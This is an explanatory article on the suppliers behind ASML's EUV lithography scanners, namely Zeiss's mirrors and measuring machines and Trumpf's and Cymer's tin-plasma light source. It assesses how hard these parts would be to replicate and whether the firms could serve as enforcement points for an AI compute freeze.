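# Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer: the suppliers behind EUV lithography as an enforcement point for an AI compute freeze

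## How does an AI compute freeze come to depend on Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer?

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength. Chip factories use it for the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large AI models. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV scanners, the machines that do the printing. ASML depends on other companies for some of the hardest parts. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also in Germany, makes the laser that powers the light source. The source itself comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought to speed up its development, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

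A compute freeze is an enforced halt to growth in the world's stock of advanced AI chips, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. A government or treaty body that wanted a freeze would need an enforcement point, a place in the supply chain where it could stop or check production. ASML is the obvious candidate, but its suppliers Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer are also candidates because ASML cannot do without them.

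Calls to slow AI grew louder in 2026, though the heads of the leading laboratories stop well short of a freeze. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower industry and delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also quotes him calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

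### Why the leading AI chips need EUV light

Lithography has something in common with developing a photograph. Light carries a circuit pattern from a master plate, the mask, to a wafer with a coat of light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist. Optics between the two shrink the pattern on the way. The factory repeats this for layer after layer, up to 100 times for one chip. How fine the pattern can be follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

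smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) is a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. The coefficient k1 stands for everything else in the process, such as the photoresist and the corrections that software makes to the mask pattern. Engineers can push k1 down, but only so far: ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* puts the physical limit at 0.25. With k1 at that limit, the two kinds of light compare as follows:

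- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm
- DUV immersion: 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

DUV immersion, the older technology, sends deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water above the wafer. Real machines print features close to the smallest that their light and optics allow. ASML gives 13 nanometres for its standard EUV scanners, and its product page for a DUV immersion model, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, gives 38, which is within about two nanometres of the limit for DUV immersion. The DUV machines already use water, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that an aperture above 1 was impossible without it. EUV still has some room to improve, because High-NA, the newer generation of EUV optics, raises the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 and prints features of 8 nanometres.

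ASML calls 13 nanometres "unreachable" with DUV light, which is true of a single exposure, but a chipmaker can get finer detail from DUV machines by printing one layer in several exposures, each filling in gaps left by the last. This multi-patterning takes longer and causes more defects. How far it can go matters for a freeze because a factory that can do without EUV can ignore an EUV embargo. However, VerWey (2024) wrote in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of the most advanced AI chips contained parts made with EUV. Even these chips use EUV only for their most intricate layers, and DUV machines print the rest.

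### The path of the light

The light is made from molten tin. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a generator shoots tin droplets about 25 microns wide, roughly a third the width of a human hair, into a vacuum at 70 metres per second. The latest sources shoot 60,000 droplets a second. Cymer's technology is central to the source, and the Dutch firm VDL Enabling Technologies supplies the source's vessel.

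Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser, called the drive laser, then hits each droplet twice. A weak pulse flattens the droplet, and a strong one turns it into plasma, an ionised gas. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* puts the temperature of this plasma at around 220,000°C, nearly 40 times that of the sun's surface. At that heat the tin gives off EUV light.

The light spreads in many directions, so a large mirror called the collector gathers it and focuses it on the entrance to the next stage. The collector faces the exploding tin and wears out in use, which matters for scanners already in factories. Zeiss lists collecting the light among the tasks of its optics, but the two modules it lists as its optical system both come later in the light's path. From here on, the optics are all mirrors in a vacuum, because glass and air absorb EUV light. Each mirror is coated with a stack of very thin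 films that reflects at most about 70 percent of the light that hits it.

The light next enters the illuminator, Zeiss's first module, which has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tons. It shapes the beam, evens it out and directs it onto the mask. Zeiss does not make the mask. VerWey lists two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, as makers of the blank plates, and Austrian and Japanese firms as makers of the machines that write the pattern on them. The light reflects off the mask carrying the pattern and enters the projection optics, Zeiss's second module, which has 20,000 parts and weighs 2 tons. Its mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. The assembled optics, which ASML calls the optical column, stand about 1.5 metres high.

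ASML builds a machine of about 180 tonnes around this path, with 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers by VerWey's count. He cites a report that ASML makes only 15 percent of it in-house. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives a similar figure, with suppliers accounting for about 80 percent of the company's bill of materials.

Indispensable suppliers are common among the 5,000 companies in this supply chain. No light reaches the wafer without the laser, the source and the mirrors, but none reaches it without the mask blanks either, and a scanner can't print anything without photoresist. Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer would stand out if nobody else could replace them for many years, which is an engineering claim that needs evidence for each part.

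ASML owns Cymer, unlike Zeiss and Trumpf, so an order to stop Cymer's deliveries is an order to part of ASML. The US government can give that order because Cymer's factory is in the United States.

### What a freeze would have to stop

A compute freeze concerns the stock of existing AI chips. Control over scanner parts acts on the flow of those parts, which affects that stock only indirectly. Much of the loose talk about lithography as an off switch for AI comes from confusing the two.

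The world already has a large stock of AI chips, and nothing that happens at Zeiss will remove any of them. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 podcast, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that the United States holds more than 30 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit). He put Chinese holdings at around one million, with nearly another million within China's reach through data centres in Southeast Asia. He called everyone's numbers hazy.

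The stock of AI chips depends on a second stock, the installed base of EUV scanners already running in chip factories. A ban on new scanners would keep chip output from rising, but the existing scanners would keep adding to the stock of chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 installed scanners turn out 10 million AI chips a year and that ASML adds 20 scanners a year. Without a ban, annual output rises to 12 million chips, then 14 million. With a ban, output stays at 10 million a year, so the stock of chips still grows by 10 million every year, less whatever wears out.

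Even the flat line is optimistic. Phones use EUV chips too, so factories could shift scanner hours from phone chips to AI chips. The scanners can also get faster. ASML says that its light source reached 250 watts in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and that it demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025, though a commercial version is some time off. If existing machines kept getting such upgrades, the same 100 scanners would print more chips each year.

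*From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*, a 2026 opinion piece republished by Formosa Deportiva, misses this distinction. It argues that the best chance of a slowdown is for a single actor to close a choke-point, that the European Union holds one in ASML, and that AI's exponential progress would halt without more data centres. The political argument for acting through ASML is worth considering, but it does not follow that progress would halt. A ban on exporting scanners would leave every existing scanner running, and better algorithms can yield more capable models from the same chips.

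A strict freeze therefore has to cover the scanners already installed. One way is to regulate the chip factories directly, which is a different enforcement point involving different governments. The other is to withhold what running scanners need, such as replacement collectors, laser parts and service visits. The usual picture of an embargo on new machines leaves out this role for the sub-suppliers, which could turn out to be the more important one.

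### Why lithography attracts those who want a freeze

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and many people can use them at once. Chips are physical, so sellers can refuse to supply them, inspectors can count them, and large clusters are hard to hide. A few companies dominate the key steps in making them, including EUV lithography. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of this approach, but they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable. They also warn that controls give people reasons to divert chips, evade the rules and build separate supply chains.

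Leading-edge lithography has only one seller. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each layer of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all market shares in percent. Lithography scores 10,000, the maximum. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier AI models about 1,150, both below the 1,800 at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated. The index has limits as a guide to enforcement. Advanced chip packaging, in which one firm does close to 90 percent of the work, scores 8,100, and a freeze could start there instead. The index also doesn't measure how quickly a new seller could appear.

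The machines are also few and slow to arrive. Zeiss says it has delivered over 300 EUV optical systems, so an inspector would be counting hundreds of scanners rather than tens of millions of chips. Each scanner cost a reported $350 million as of 2023, and VerWey describes buyers waiting for ASML to clear its back orders. A finished scanner ships in 40 containers, so smuggling one is hard to imagine.

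Governments already restrict sales of lithography machines, but for a different purpose. The Netherlands bars Chinese firms from buying EUV scanners, and Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, said on ChinaTalk that he wants to extend the ban to DUV immersion machines to preserve America's lead in computing power. He argues that lithography is the hardest step in chipmaking for China to replicate. A compute freeze would also rely on lithography being hard to replicate, but it would not aim to preserve America's lead. It would have to bind factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States as well, whose owners are ASML's customers and whose governments are mostly friendly with the Netherlands. Export controls on China are therefore weak evidence that a general freeze could hold.

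### Whether control lasts longer one layer down

A freeze enforced at ASML would end when someone else could supply scanners or when the governments behind it gave in. The question is whether enforcement at Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer would delay either outcome.

There is a simple argument that control over EUV scanners would last longer if several governments held it. A scanner needs contributions from Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer, so any government that can stop one of them can stop EUV scanners altogether, and deliveries resume only when every such government agrees. An order to Zeiss could also cover the older DUV machines, since ASML says that all its lithography systems since the late 1980s have contained Zeiss optics.

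However, an outsider that ASML refuses to supply must already find its own mirrors and light source to copy a scanner. Moving the control from ASML to its suppliers delays that outsider further only if it could otherwise have bought the parts, from the suppliers or through an intermediary. If Zeiss would never sell EUV mirrors to anyone but ASML, forbidding it to do so changes little for the copier. Orders to the suppliers may also take effect later than an order to ASML, since ASML could keep assembling scanners from parts it had in stock.

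Five tests allow a comparison between the sub-suppliers and ASML:

- Replication time: the years a determined outsider would need to make an equivalent part in useful numbers. The last three words carry weight. ASML's first prototype of 2010 gave one watt of EUV light, and the company needed eight more years to reach a source fit for volume production.
- Legal control: whether a government can lawfully order the company to stop, and whether the order would survive the courts, an election or a move of the work abroad.
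- Speed of effect: the time between the order and a fall in the output of chips, with spare parts and half-built scanners as the buffer.
- Verifiability: whether outsiders could confirm that no parts, tools or know-how were leaking to a hidden buyer. A 3.5-ton optical system is easier to watch than an engineer who changes jobs.
- Exposure to counter-pressure: what customers, rival governments and the company's own suppliers could do to make the company or its government give in.

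The tests are not equally important. Replication time sets an upper limit on how long a freeze can last, because once others can make the restricted item, the freeze is over whatever the law says. Counter-pressure probably decides most cases before that limit is reached. A freeze that would take fifteen years to engineer around can still collapse within months if the government behind it backs down. Speed also matters, because chips made between the order and its effect add to the stock that the freeze was supposed to keep constant.

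## Why are Zeiss's EUV mirrors so hard to copy?

Zeiss's EUV mirrors are hard to copy because the coating that reflects EUV light must go on large curved mirrors whose shape is correct to a fraction of an atom's width, and because the machines that check that shape are hard to build. The coating itself is not a secret, and laboratories outside Zeiss have made good versions of it since at least 2001.

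### How a mirror reflects light that everything absorbs

A photon of 13.5-nanometre light carries about 92 electronvolts of energy, enough to knock electrons out of any atom. Air therefore absorbs the light, and so does glass, which rules out lenses. Ordinary mirrors also fail when the light arrives nearly head-on. Bare polished molybdenum reflects less than 0.2 percent of it.

A multilayer mirror adds up many such weak reflections. It consists of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon, and a little light bounces back from every boundary between the two. If the films have the right thickness, the returning waves line up crest to crest. The heights of waves in step add together, and brightness goes with the square of the height, so ten equal reflections in step are a hundred times as bright as one. The right thickness follows from the Bragg condition:

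2 × d × cos θ ≈ λ

Here d is the thickness of one molybdenum-silicon pair, θ is the incoming light's angle from the perpendicular, and λ is the wavelength. For light arriving head-on, d is half the wavelength, or 6.75 nanometres. The actual thickness is slightly larger because the wavelength is a little longer inside the films. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) gives 6.93 nanometres, about 3.0 of molybdenum and 3.9 of silicon.

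Light strikes a curved mirror at different angles in different places, so the thickness of the films has to vary across it. In that 2026 paper's design, the pairs of films on one mirror thicken from 6.93 nanometres to 10.51 nanometres where the light arrives at 47.8 degrees. Someone who can coat a flat sample evenly still has to learn to vary the thickness very precisely across a curved mirror.

Each pair also absorbs some light, so the deepest pairs add almost nothing, and designers usually stop at 50 or 60. In *EUV multilayer coatings* (2012), Yulin, Feigl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOF, a German research institute that developed EUV coatings with Zeiss, calculated that a perfect stack would reflect at most 75.4 percent of the light. The best measured mirror they listed reflected 70.15 percent. They attributed the gap to atoms mixing at the layer boundaries, roughness at those boundaries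 and oxidation of the top surface.

Much of the lost reflectivity comes from molybdenum and silicon reacting where they touch, which blurs the boundary between layers and shrinks each pair by about half a nanometre. In *Improved Reflectance and Stability of Mo/Si Multilayers*, Bajt, Alameda and colleagues (2001) separated the two materials with boron carbide films 0.25 to 0.4 nanometres thick. The shrinkage fell by about 30 percent, and reflectivity rose to 70.0 percent, from 68.2 percent for their best standard coating.

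The record has barely risen since then. By 2012 four groups were within 0.6 points of one another, and Yulin and colleagues expected at most another one or two points. The coating recipe would therefore make a poor enforcement point. But Bait and colleagues got their 70 percent on silicon wafers and on flat pieces of silica 2.5 centimetres across, and a scanner needs it on large curved mirrors.

### The light budget

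Losing 30 percent of the light at one mirror would be bearable, but a scanner has many. Laser Focus World's *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography* describes projection optics with six mirrors. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* gives four for the illuminator of a Low-NA scanner, the current standard generation. The mask is itself a multilayer mirror, so the light reflects eleven times between leaving the source and reaching the wafer. At 68 percent each time, the share that arrives is:

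0.68¹¹ ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percent

The collector, inside the source, adds a twelfth reflection and cuts the share of light reaching the wafer to about 1.0 percent. Laser Focus World similarly puts transmission through the whole optical train below 1 percent. In *Despite superior efficiency, Japanese four-mirror EUV setup unlikely to make waves*, van Gerven (2024) counts ten mirrors in today's machines, which agrees with this count if he leaves out the mask and the collector. If 250 watts enter the scanner, at most 3.6 watts reach the wafer.

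The same multiplication makes small gains in reflectivity valuable. Raising each reflection from 68 to 69 percent would put about 17 percent more light on the wafer, since (0.69 / 0.68)¹¹ ≈ 1.17. A scanner has to move the wafer more slowly when it has less light, so most of that gain would turn into more wafers per hour.

Losses multiply from mirror to mirror, so if a copier's mirrors reflected 64 percent of the light instead of 68 percent, they would deliver about half as much. The copier's scanner would then print roughly half as many wafers, or need a light source twice as strong. Poor reflectivity would therefore delay production in useful numbers, but the copier could still make some chips.

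The eleven mirrors must be closely matched, because each reflects a band of wavelengths only about half a nanometre wide and light gets through only where all the bands overlap. *Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2019), a set of Zeiss slides, reports that the company controls layer thickness to better than 0.2 percent. For a pair of films 6.95 nanometres thick, that is 14 picometres (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre). Yulin and colleagues give nearly the same tolerance, 15 picometres, for the coating of a collector more than 66 centimetres wide. A silicon atom is about 210 picometres across, so these figures can only be averages over very many atoms.

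The coating also has to last. Yulin and colleagues report a test in which the reflectivity of a mirror with silicon on top fell from 68.0 to 45.6 percent after a heavy dose of EUV light in the presence of water vapour. Manufacturers protect the stack with a cap of ruthenium or an oxide, less than 2 nanometres thick. The industry's goal was a reflectivity loss of under 1 percent in 30,000 hours, about three and a half years of continuous use.

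### The shape budget

A mirror can reflect well and still be useless. If its surface has a bump, the light that hits the bump turns back early and gets ahead of the rest, and the waves no longer meet in step at the wafer. Optical designers use a rule of thumb here: an image is about as sharp as physics allows if the wavefront error, averaged as a root mean square (rms), stays below 1/14 of the wavelength. A point of light then keeps about 80 percent of its ideal peak brightness. For six projection mirrors the rule works out as follows:

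- All six mirrors together: 13.5 nm / 14 ≈ 0.96 nm.
- Each mirror's share: 0.96 nm / √6 ≈ 0.39 nm. The division is by √6 because independent errors partly cancel.
- Each mirror's surface: 0.39 nm / 2 ≈ 0.2 nm, because light travels the height of a bump twice, once on the way in and once on the way out.

So the surface of each mirror may deviate from its ideal shape by about the width of one silicon atom, on average, across its whole area. Migura gives figures for four generations of Zeiss optics. They cover the overall shape and two finer scales of roughness, all in picometres rms:

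| Optics | Overall shape | Mid-scale roughness | Fine roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Exposure Tool | 350 | 250 | 300 |
| Alpha Demo Tool | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| 3100 | 140 | 130 | 150 |
| 3300 and 3400 (volume production) | under 50 | under 80 | under 100 |

The production mirrors are about four times better than the rule of thumb requires. Six of them at 50 picometres would give a wavefront error of 0.24 nanometres, or 1/55 of the wavelength. Chipmakers need that margin because they print close to the physical limit, where small errors blur or shift the pattern, and because mounting and heat add further error.

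A copier would have something useful once it matched the 3100 optics, which Zeiss made for ASML's pre-production scanner of about 2010. These already met the 0.2-nanometre rule and had a numerical aperture of 0.25. *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives their resolution as 27 nanometres, which is much coarser than the 13 nanometres of today's EUV scanners but finer than the 38 nanometres of DUV immersion in a single exposure. Estimates of replication time based on Zeiss's present standard will therefore probably be too long.

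The two roughness columns matter for different reasons. Mid-scale roughness scatters light into parts of the image that should stay dark, which lowers contrast. The scattered share grows with the inverse square of the wavelength, so a surface scatters about 200 times as much light at 13.5 nanometres as at 193 nanometres. By the usual estimate, six mirrors with 80 picometres of mid-scale roughness scatter about 3 percent of the light, and six with 130 picometres scatter about 9 percent. Fine roughness scatters light out of the image altogether. Bait and colleagues found that each additional 0.1 nanometres of it reduced reflectivity by about two percentage points, so a copier whose mirrors had more fine roughness would also lose light.

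Zeiss illustrates its precision by enlarging a mirror to the size of Germany, where it says the largest deviation would be 0.1 millimetres high. ASML uses the same comparison with 1 millimetre. Migura's slide shows that the smaller number comes from a deviation of 50 picometres on a mirror 45 centimetres wide. But that is the rms deviation, and the tallest bump on any surface is several times higher. On the enlarged mirror, 0.1 millimetres would therefore be the typical deviation, not the largest.

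### From a block of glass to a finished optic

Each mirror starts as a block of material that barely expands when it warms. The mirror heats up in use because it absorbs about a third of the light that hits it, and ordinary optical glass 5 centimetres thick grows by about 3.5 nanometres when it warms by a hundredth of a degree. Bait and colleagues expected makers to use Zerodur or ULE, whose expansion is close to zero. A large block of Zerodur takes months of melting and controlled cooling, then months more of heat treatment to form the crystals that make it stable.

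Zeiss then grinds the block to its rough shape and polishes it with a computer-controlled tool that spends longer on high spots. For the last corrections it uses ion-beam figuring, in which a beam of charged atoms knocks material off the surface in a vacuum without a tool touching the mirror. After each pass, technicians measure the surface and calculate where the next pass should remove material.

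The loop repeats many times. *High NA EUV optics* (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021) showed a High-NA mirror partway through this process with an error of 0.5 nanometres rms, against a target below 0.03 nanometres. *ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, June 2022) reported the first High-NA mirrors within final specification.

Repetition alone does not guarantee success, because fixing errors at one of the three scales can create errors at another. For example, a small polishing tool can flatten a broad hill but leave ripples about as wide as the tool. Bait and colleagues called it a considerable challenge to meet the limits at all three scales at once. The work depends on craft as much as physics, and little of that craft is described in published papers.

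Coating a mirror is faster than polishing it, but a bad coating run puts months of polishing at risk. In the magnetron sputtering that Bait and colleagues used, argon ions knock atoms off a block of molybdenum or silicon, and the atoms settle on a mirror that spins as it passes overhead. The speed of the pass sets the thickness. A full stack took less than an hour. The finished coating can bend the mirror by pulling on it. Migura lists a coating stress of 100 megapascals among Zeiss's parameters, and the Livermore laboratory's 2001 roadmap allowed the coating to add only 0.025 nanometres of shape error in a commercial machine.

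Assembly is the last stage. Gräupner and colleagues describe how technicians glue each mirror into its mount, build it into a module and test how the module responds to movement. They fit the modules to one frame and the position sensors to another. Then they clean everything, check for leaks and align the mirrors. For High-NA, the finished system has to control the tilt of its mirrors to less than 0.1 billionths of a radian. Tilting a one-metre-wide mirror by that angle moves its far edge by 0.1 nanometres, less than half the width of a silicon atom.

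### Why the measuring machines are as hard to copy as the mirrors

The polishing loop can only remove errors that the measurement detects. If the instrument is wrong by 0.1 nanometres, even a perfect polishing machine will polish that error into the mirror, and the mirror will still measure as flawless. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990. The maker of its main mirror had polished it very accurately to the wrong shape because a lens in the testing device was about a millimetre out of place.

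Zeiss measures a mirror's shape with interferometers, which combine light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam. The resulting pattern shows differences in height. The reference is fairly easy to make for a flat or spherical mirror, but EUV mirrors are neither, and some of the High-NA mirrors have no axis of symmetry at all. Each design therefore needs a reference that matches its shape, and any flaw in that reference ends up in the mirror.

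High-NA mirrors are hard to copy partly because they are hard to measure. Warming a metre of air by a thousandth of a degree changes the optical path of a beam through it by about one nanometre, some thirty times the tolerance on a High-NA mirror. Zeiss therefore measures these mirrors in a vacuum chamber five metres wide and ten long. According to ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV lithography*, measuring systems that precise did not exist for such mirrors, so the company developed them with ASML. The measuring machine has more than 100,000 parts, weighs over 150 tons and is the most complex machine Zeiss has ever built. A complete EUV scanner has about as many parts and is not much heavier, so a copier of High-NA mirrors would have to build a machine on nearly the scale of a scanner just to test its mirrors.

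No supplier sells these measuring instruments, and a new one is hard to check. The obvious way is to measure a mirror of known shape, but knowing a mirror's shape to 30 picometres already requires an instrument that can measure it. Zeiss solved this problem gradually, as each generation of optics gave it better mirrors and images from working scanners to check its instruments against. A newcomer has no earlier generation to use. Reflectivity is easier to measure, because Bait and colleagues could do it for small samples at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator that many countries have. Large mirrors need a special instrument, which Zeiss had working by 2022.

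Most of this evidence comes from Zeiss, which benefits when customers and governments believe its work is impossible to copy. The dates are harder to dispute. According to ZEISS's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025), the company's EUV work goes back to a workshop in 1995, when many people thought the technology infeasible, and the first series-produced optics left the factory in 2012. But much of those 17 years went into finding out whether EUV could work at all, and a copier already knows that it can.

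High-NA is a second reference point. Zeiss had finished the design and started making mirrors by June 2019, and it delivered the first projection optics in July 2023. The most experienced maker in the world therefore needed four years from a finished design, with new factory buildings already under construction. High-NA optics are harder to make than the older ones, so an outsider copying the older kind could take less time, but it would be surprising if a newcomer with no design and no measuring machines did.

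### What High-NA adds

High-NA optics collect light from a wider cone, which requires bigger mirrors. ZEISS says the projection optics have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons, and the illuminator has more than 25,000 parts and weighs 6 tons. It also says the whole system is about seven times larger in volume and weight than the current one, although by its published weights the system is about five times heavier. Individual mirrors weigh several hundred kilograms, ten times as much as current ones, and each takes months to machine.

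The mirrors are hard to copy because of their optical design as well as their size. If the cones of light hitting and reflecting off the mask were made wider, they would overlap. Tilting them further from head-on would separate them, but then the raised pattern on the mask would cast shadows and the image would lose contrast. Zeiss solved this with optics that shrink the pattern eight times in one direction and four times in the other, so one exposure covers only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the usual area. Zeiss also designed the projection optics with a blocked centre, so that light hits the mirrors closer to head-on, the angle at which their multilayer coatings reflect best.

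Bits&Chips reports that the new High-NA illuminator has three mirrors instead of four, and removing a mirror that reflects 68 percent of the light increases the amount that gets through by almost half.

An outsider trying to escape a freeze would not need High-NA optics, since Low-NA scanners already make the leading AI chips. High-NA matters more for how far ahead existing chipmakers would stay. It also occupies about 2,000 of the roughly 9,300 people in Zeiss's semiconductor division.

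### Too few factories

Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that ASML's latest annual report describes its output as limited by Zeiss's capacity to produce optics. The annual report also names Zeiss as the only supplier of ASML's collectors, the part that wears out in running scanners. A lack of money does not seem to be the obstacle, since ASML had lent Zeiss's semiconductor division €1.91 billion by the end of 2025 and paid another €1.19 billion in advance.

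According to Tom's Hardware, only two places in the world can build the optical columns for ASML's scanners, the German towns of Oberkochen and Wetzlar. Oberkochen may be the only one that can build them for EUV. Gräupner and colleagues show the High-NA buildings for optics, measurement, coating and assembly all at Oberkochen, while the new factory at Wetzlar will make DUV systems and "other high-tech products", according to ZEISS (2024). A government that wanted to stop or inspect the production of EUV optics might therefore have to watch only one campus.

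Zeiss is expanding that campus by around 25,000 square metres. It broke ground in May 2022, and the first staff moved in during July 2026. Those four years are weak evidence of how hard the factories are to build, because ZEISS (2026) describes the first building as offices, with a restaurant to follow. Further buildings will open in stages. Clean production halls are slow to build in any industry, and a company adding to a busy site has to keep production running in the meantime. The timeline is better evidence of how slowly Zeiss can add floor space than of how long an outsider would need to learn to make the mirrors.

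Zeiss's output is growing faster than its buildings. Kaumanns and colleagues counted more than 280 Low-NA systems shipped to ASML by June 2024, up from more than 180 two years earlier. At that rate, the total by late 2026 would be nearer 400 than the "over 300" on Zeiss's website. ASML expects to make about 65 Low-NA scanners in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027. It is considering the same increase again for 2028, which would bring production to about 110 a year. This growth makes Zeiss's long lead less valuable for a freeze, because each year that governments wait adds more scanners to the installed base than the year before.

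## How do Trumpf's laser and Cymer's source make EUV light?

Trumpf's laser and Cymer's source make EUV light by turning droplets of molten tin into plasma, up to 60,000 times a second. A chip factory needs a source of several hundred watts because Zeiss's mirrors deliver at most about 1.4 percent of the light that enters a scanner to the wafer. Getting some EUV light out of hot tin is fairly easy, but the companies took until 2018 to get enough, because they had to hit every droplet, keep reflected light out of the laser and keep tin off the nearest mirror, all in a machine that runs day and night.

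### One cycle of the source

The droplet generator holds tin above its melting point of 232°C and forces it through a fine nozzle. Vibration breaks the jet into equal droplets about 25 microns wide. TRUMPF gives a rate of 50,000 droplets a second, while ASML gives 60,000 for its latest commercial sources. *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine*, a newsletter article (Frontier | Winston, 2026), explains that machines of the last decade ran at 50,000 and the newest run at 60,000. At 60,000 droplets a second and a speed of 70 metres a second, the droplets fly 1.2 millimetres apart, and the source has 17 microseconds for each one.

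The laser hits each tin droplet twice because its beam is wider than the droplet, so much of the light from a single strong pulse would miss. A weak pre-pulse first flattens the droplet into a disc, which catches more of the main pulse. The disc needs time to spread, and *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (2021) puts the delay in the range of microseconds. The tin moves 70 microns each microsecond, nearly three times the droplet's original width, so the main pulse has to hit a different spot from the pre-pulse. According to *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* (2021), EUV sources could not have reached industrial power without these two steps.

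The main pulse carries most of the energy. A 40-kilowatt laser hitting 60,000 droplets a second can deliver about two-thirds of a joule to each. Because the pulse lasts only about a tenth of a microsecond, its power briefly reaches several megawatts. The tin turns to plasma, and its atoms each lose roughly 8 to 14 electrons. As the remaining electrons jump between energy levels, they emit light, much of it near 13.5 nanometres. Tin ions with too few or too many electrons emit less light near that wavelength, so engineers adjust the laser and the shape of the tin to get the right mixture.

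The collector sits on the same side of the plasma as the laser, and the beam passes through a hole in the collector's centre. The collector focuses the light to a point at the entrance to the scanner, called the intermediate focus. When ASML gives a source's power as 250 or 600 watts, it means the EUV light available at that point.

### Why the laser uses infrared light

Together, the scanner's mirrors limit the usable light to a band of wavelengths about 2 percent wide, or 0.27 nanometres. A source's conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes light in this band, counting only light emitted into the hemisphere facing the laser.

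The laser's wavelength strongly affects this share. *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020) describes the trade-off. A short-wavelength laser deposits its energy in dense plasma, which absorbs its own EUV light and re-emits it over a wider range of wavelengths, so more of it falls outside the band. A long-wavelength laser deposits its energy in thinner plasma, where the EUV light escapes with less of this broadening but less of the laser beam is absorbed. Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser is at the long end, with a wavelength of 10.6 microns.

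The 10.6-micron wavelength of today's carbon dioxide lasers may not be the best. In the simulations of *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022), conversion efficiency peaked near 4 microns. Solid-state lasers, which use a crystal instead of a gas, also turn more of their electricity into light. According to an estimate in the 2021 paper on 2-micron lasers, a conversion efficiency of 3 percent might be enough for such a laser to produce as much EUV light per unit of electricity as today's carbon dioxide sources.

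Anyone copying the light source could use a different laser from Trumpf's if it produced a comparable amount of EUV light, and more than one type is physically possible. But the evidence for these alternatives comes from simulations and laboratory experiments, while every EUV scanner in a chip factory uses a carbon dioxide laser. Nobody has a substitute for the polished multilayer mirrors.

### The drive laser

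The drive laser amplifies small, precise pulses in steps. Two seed lasers produce pulses of a few watts. According to Frontier | Winston, a preamplifier raises them to about 100 watts, and four power amplifiers in series bring them to 40 kilowatts, more than 10,000 times the starting power. The seed lasers came from Access Laser, a small company near Seattle in which Trumpf bought an 85 percent stake in 2017, according to *Trumpf consolidates EUV lithography supply chain with Access Laser deal* (2017).

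Each amplifier is a tube of carbon dioxide mixed with nitrogen and helium. Radio waves excite the gas, and the excited molecules add energy to each laser pulse that passes through. The gas circulates at high speed to carry heat away. The beam enters and leaves through windows of synthetic diamond, which absorbs very little of the light and conducts heat well.

The gas needs time to recover between pulses. *Beam Quality of Pulsed High Power CO2-Lasers* (Kaschke, 2018), a set of slides from a Trumpf engineer, reports that when the company fired pulses 20 percent more often, average power rose by only 10 percent, because each pulse had about 10 percent less energy. Increasing the flow of cooling water by about 60 percent and using a better gas mixture each added about 1 percent to the power, and matching the beam more carefully to each amplifier added 2 percent. In simulations, a fifth amplifier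 added about 40 percent.

But progress came mainly from shorter, sharper pulses, which got more EUV light out of each droplet, rather than from higher average power. The laser behind the 250-watt source had 13 percent less average power than an earlier generation but 82 percent more peak power, because Trumpf had made the pulses shorter. Someone who matched the laser's average power but not its pulses would therefore get a much weaker source.

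Reflected light was the hardest problem, according to Frontier | Winston. The tin and the optics send part of the beam back towards the laser, and the amplifiers strengthen light in both directions. Even one ten-thousandth of a 40-kilowatt beam would be 4 watts, about as strong as the seed pulse. The returning light would use up energy meant for the next pulse and could damage the seed lasers. In December 2013, Trumpf filed a patent on a way to block it, and the module based on this patent roughly doubled the EUV light per shot.

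Even with that module, Trumpf could not use the amplifiers at full power on the droplets because the reflection was too strong, according to Kaschke's slides. The engineers instead redistributed the amplification among the four stages, which slightly lowered the power but greatly reduced the reflected light. This setting delivered about the same average power to the tin as earlier generations, but more than twice the peak power.

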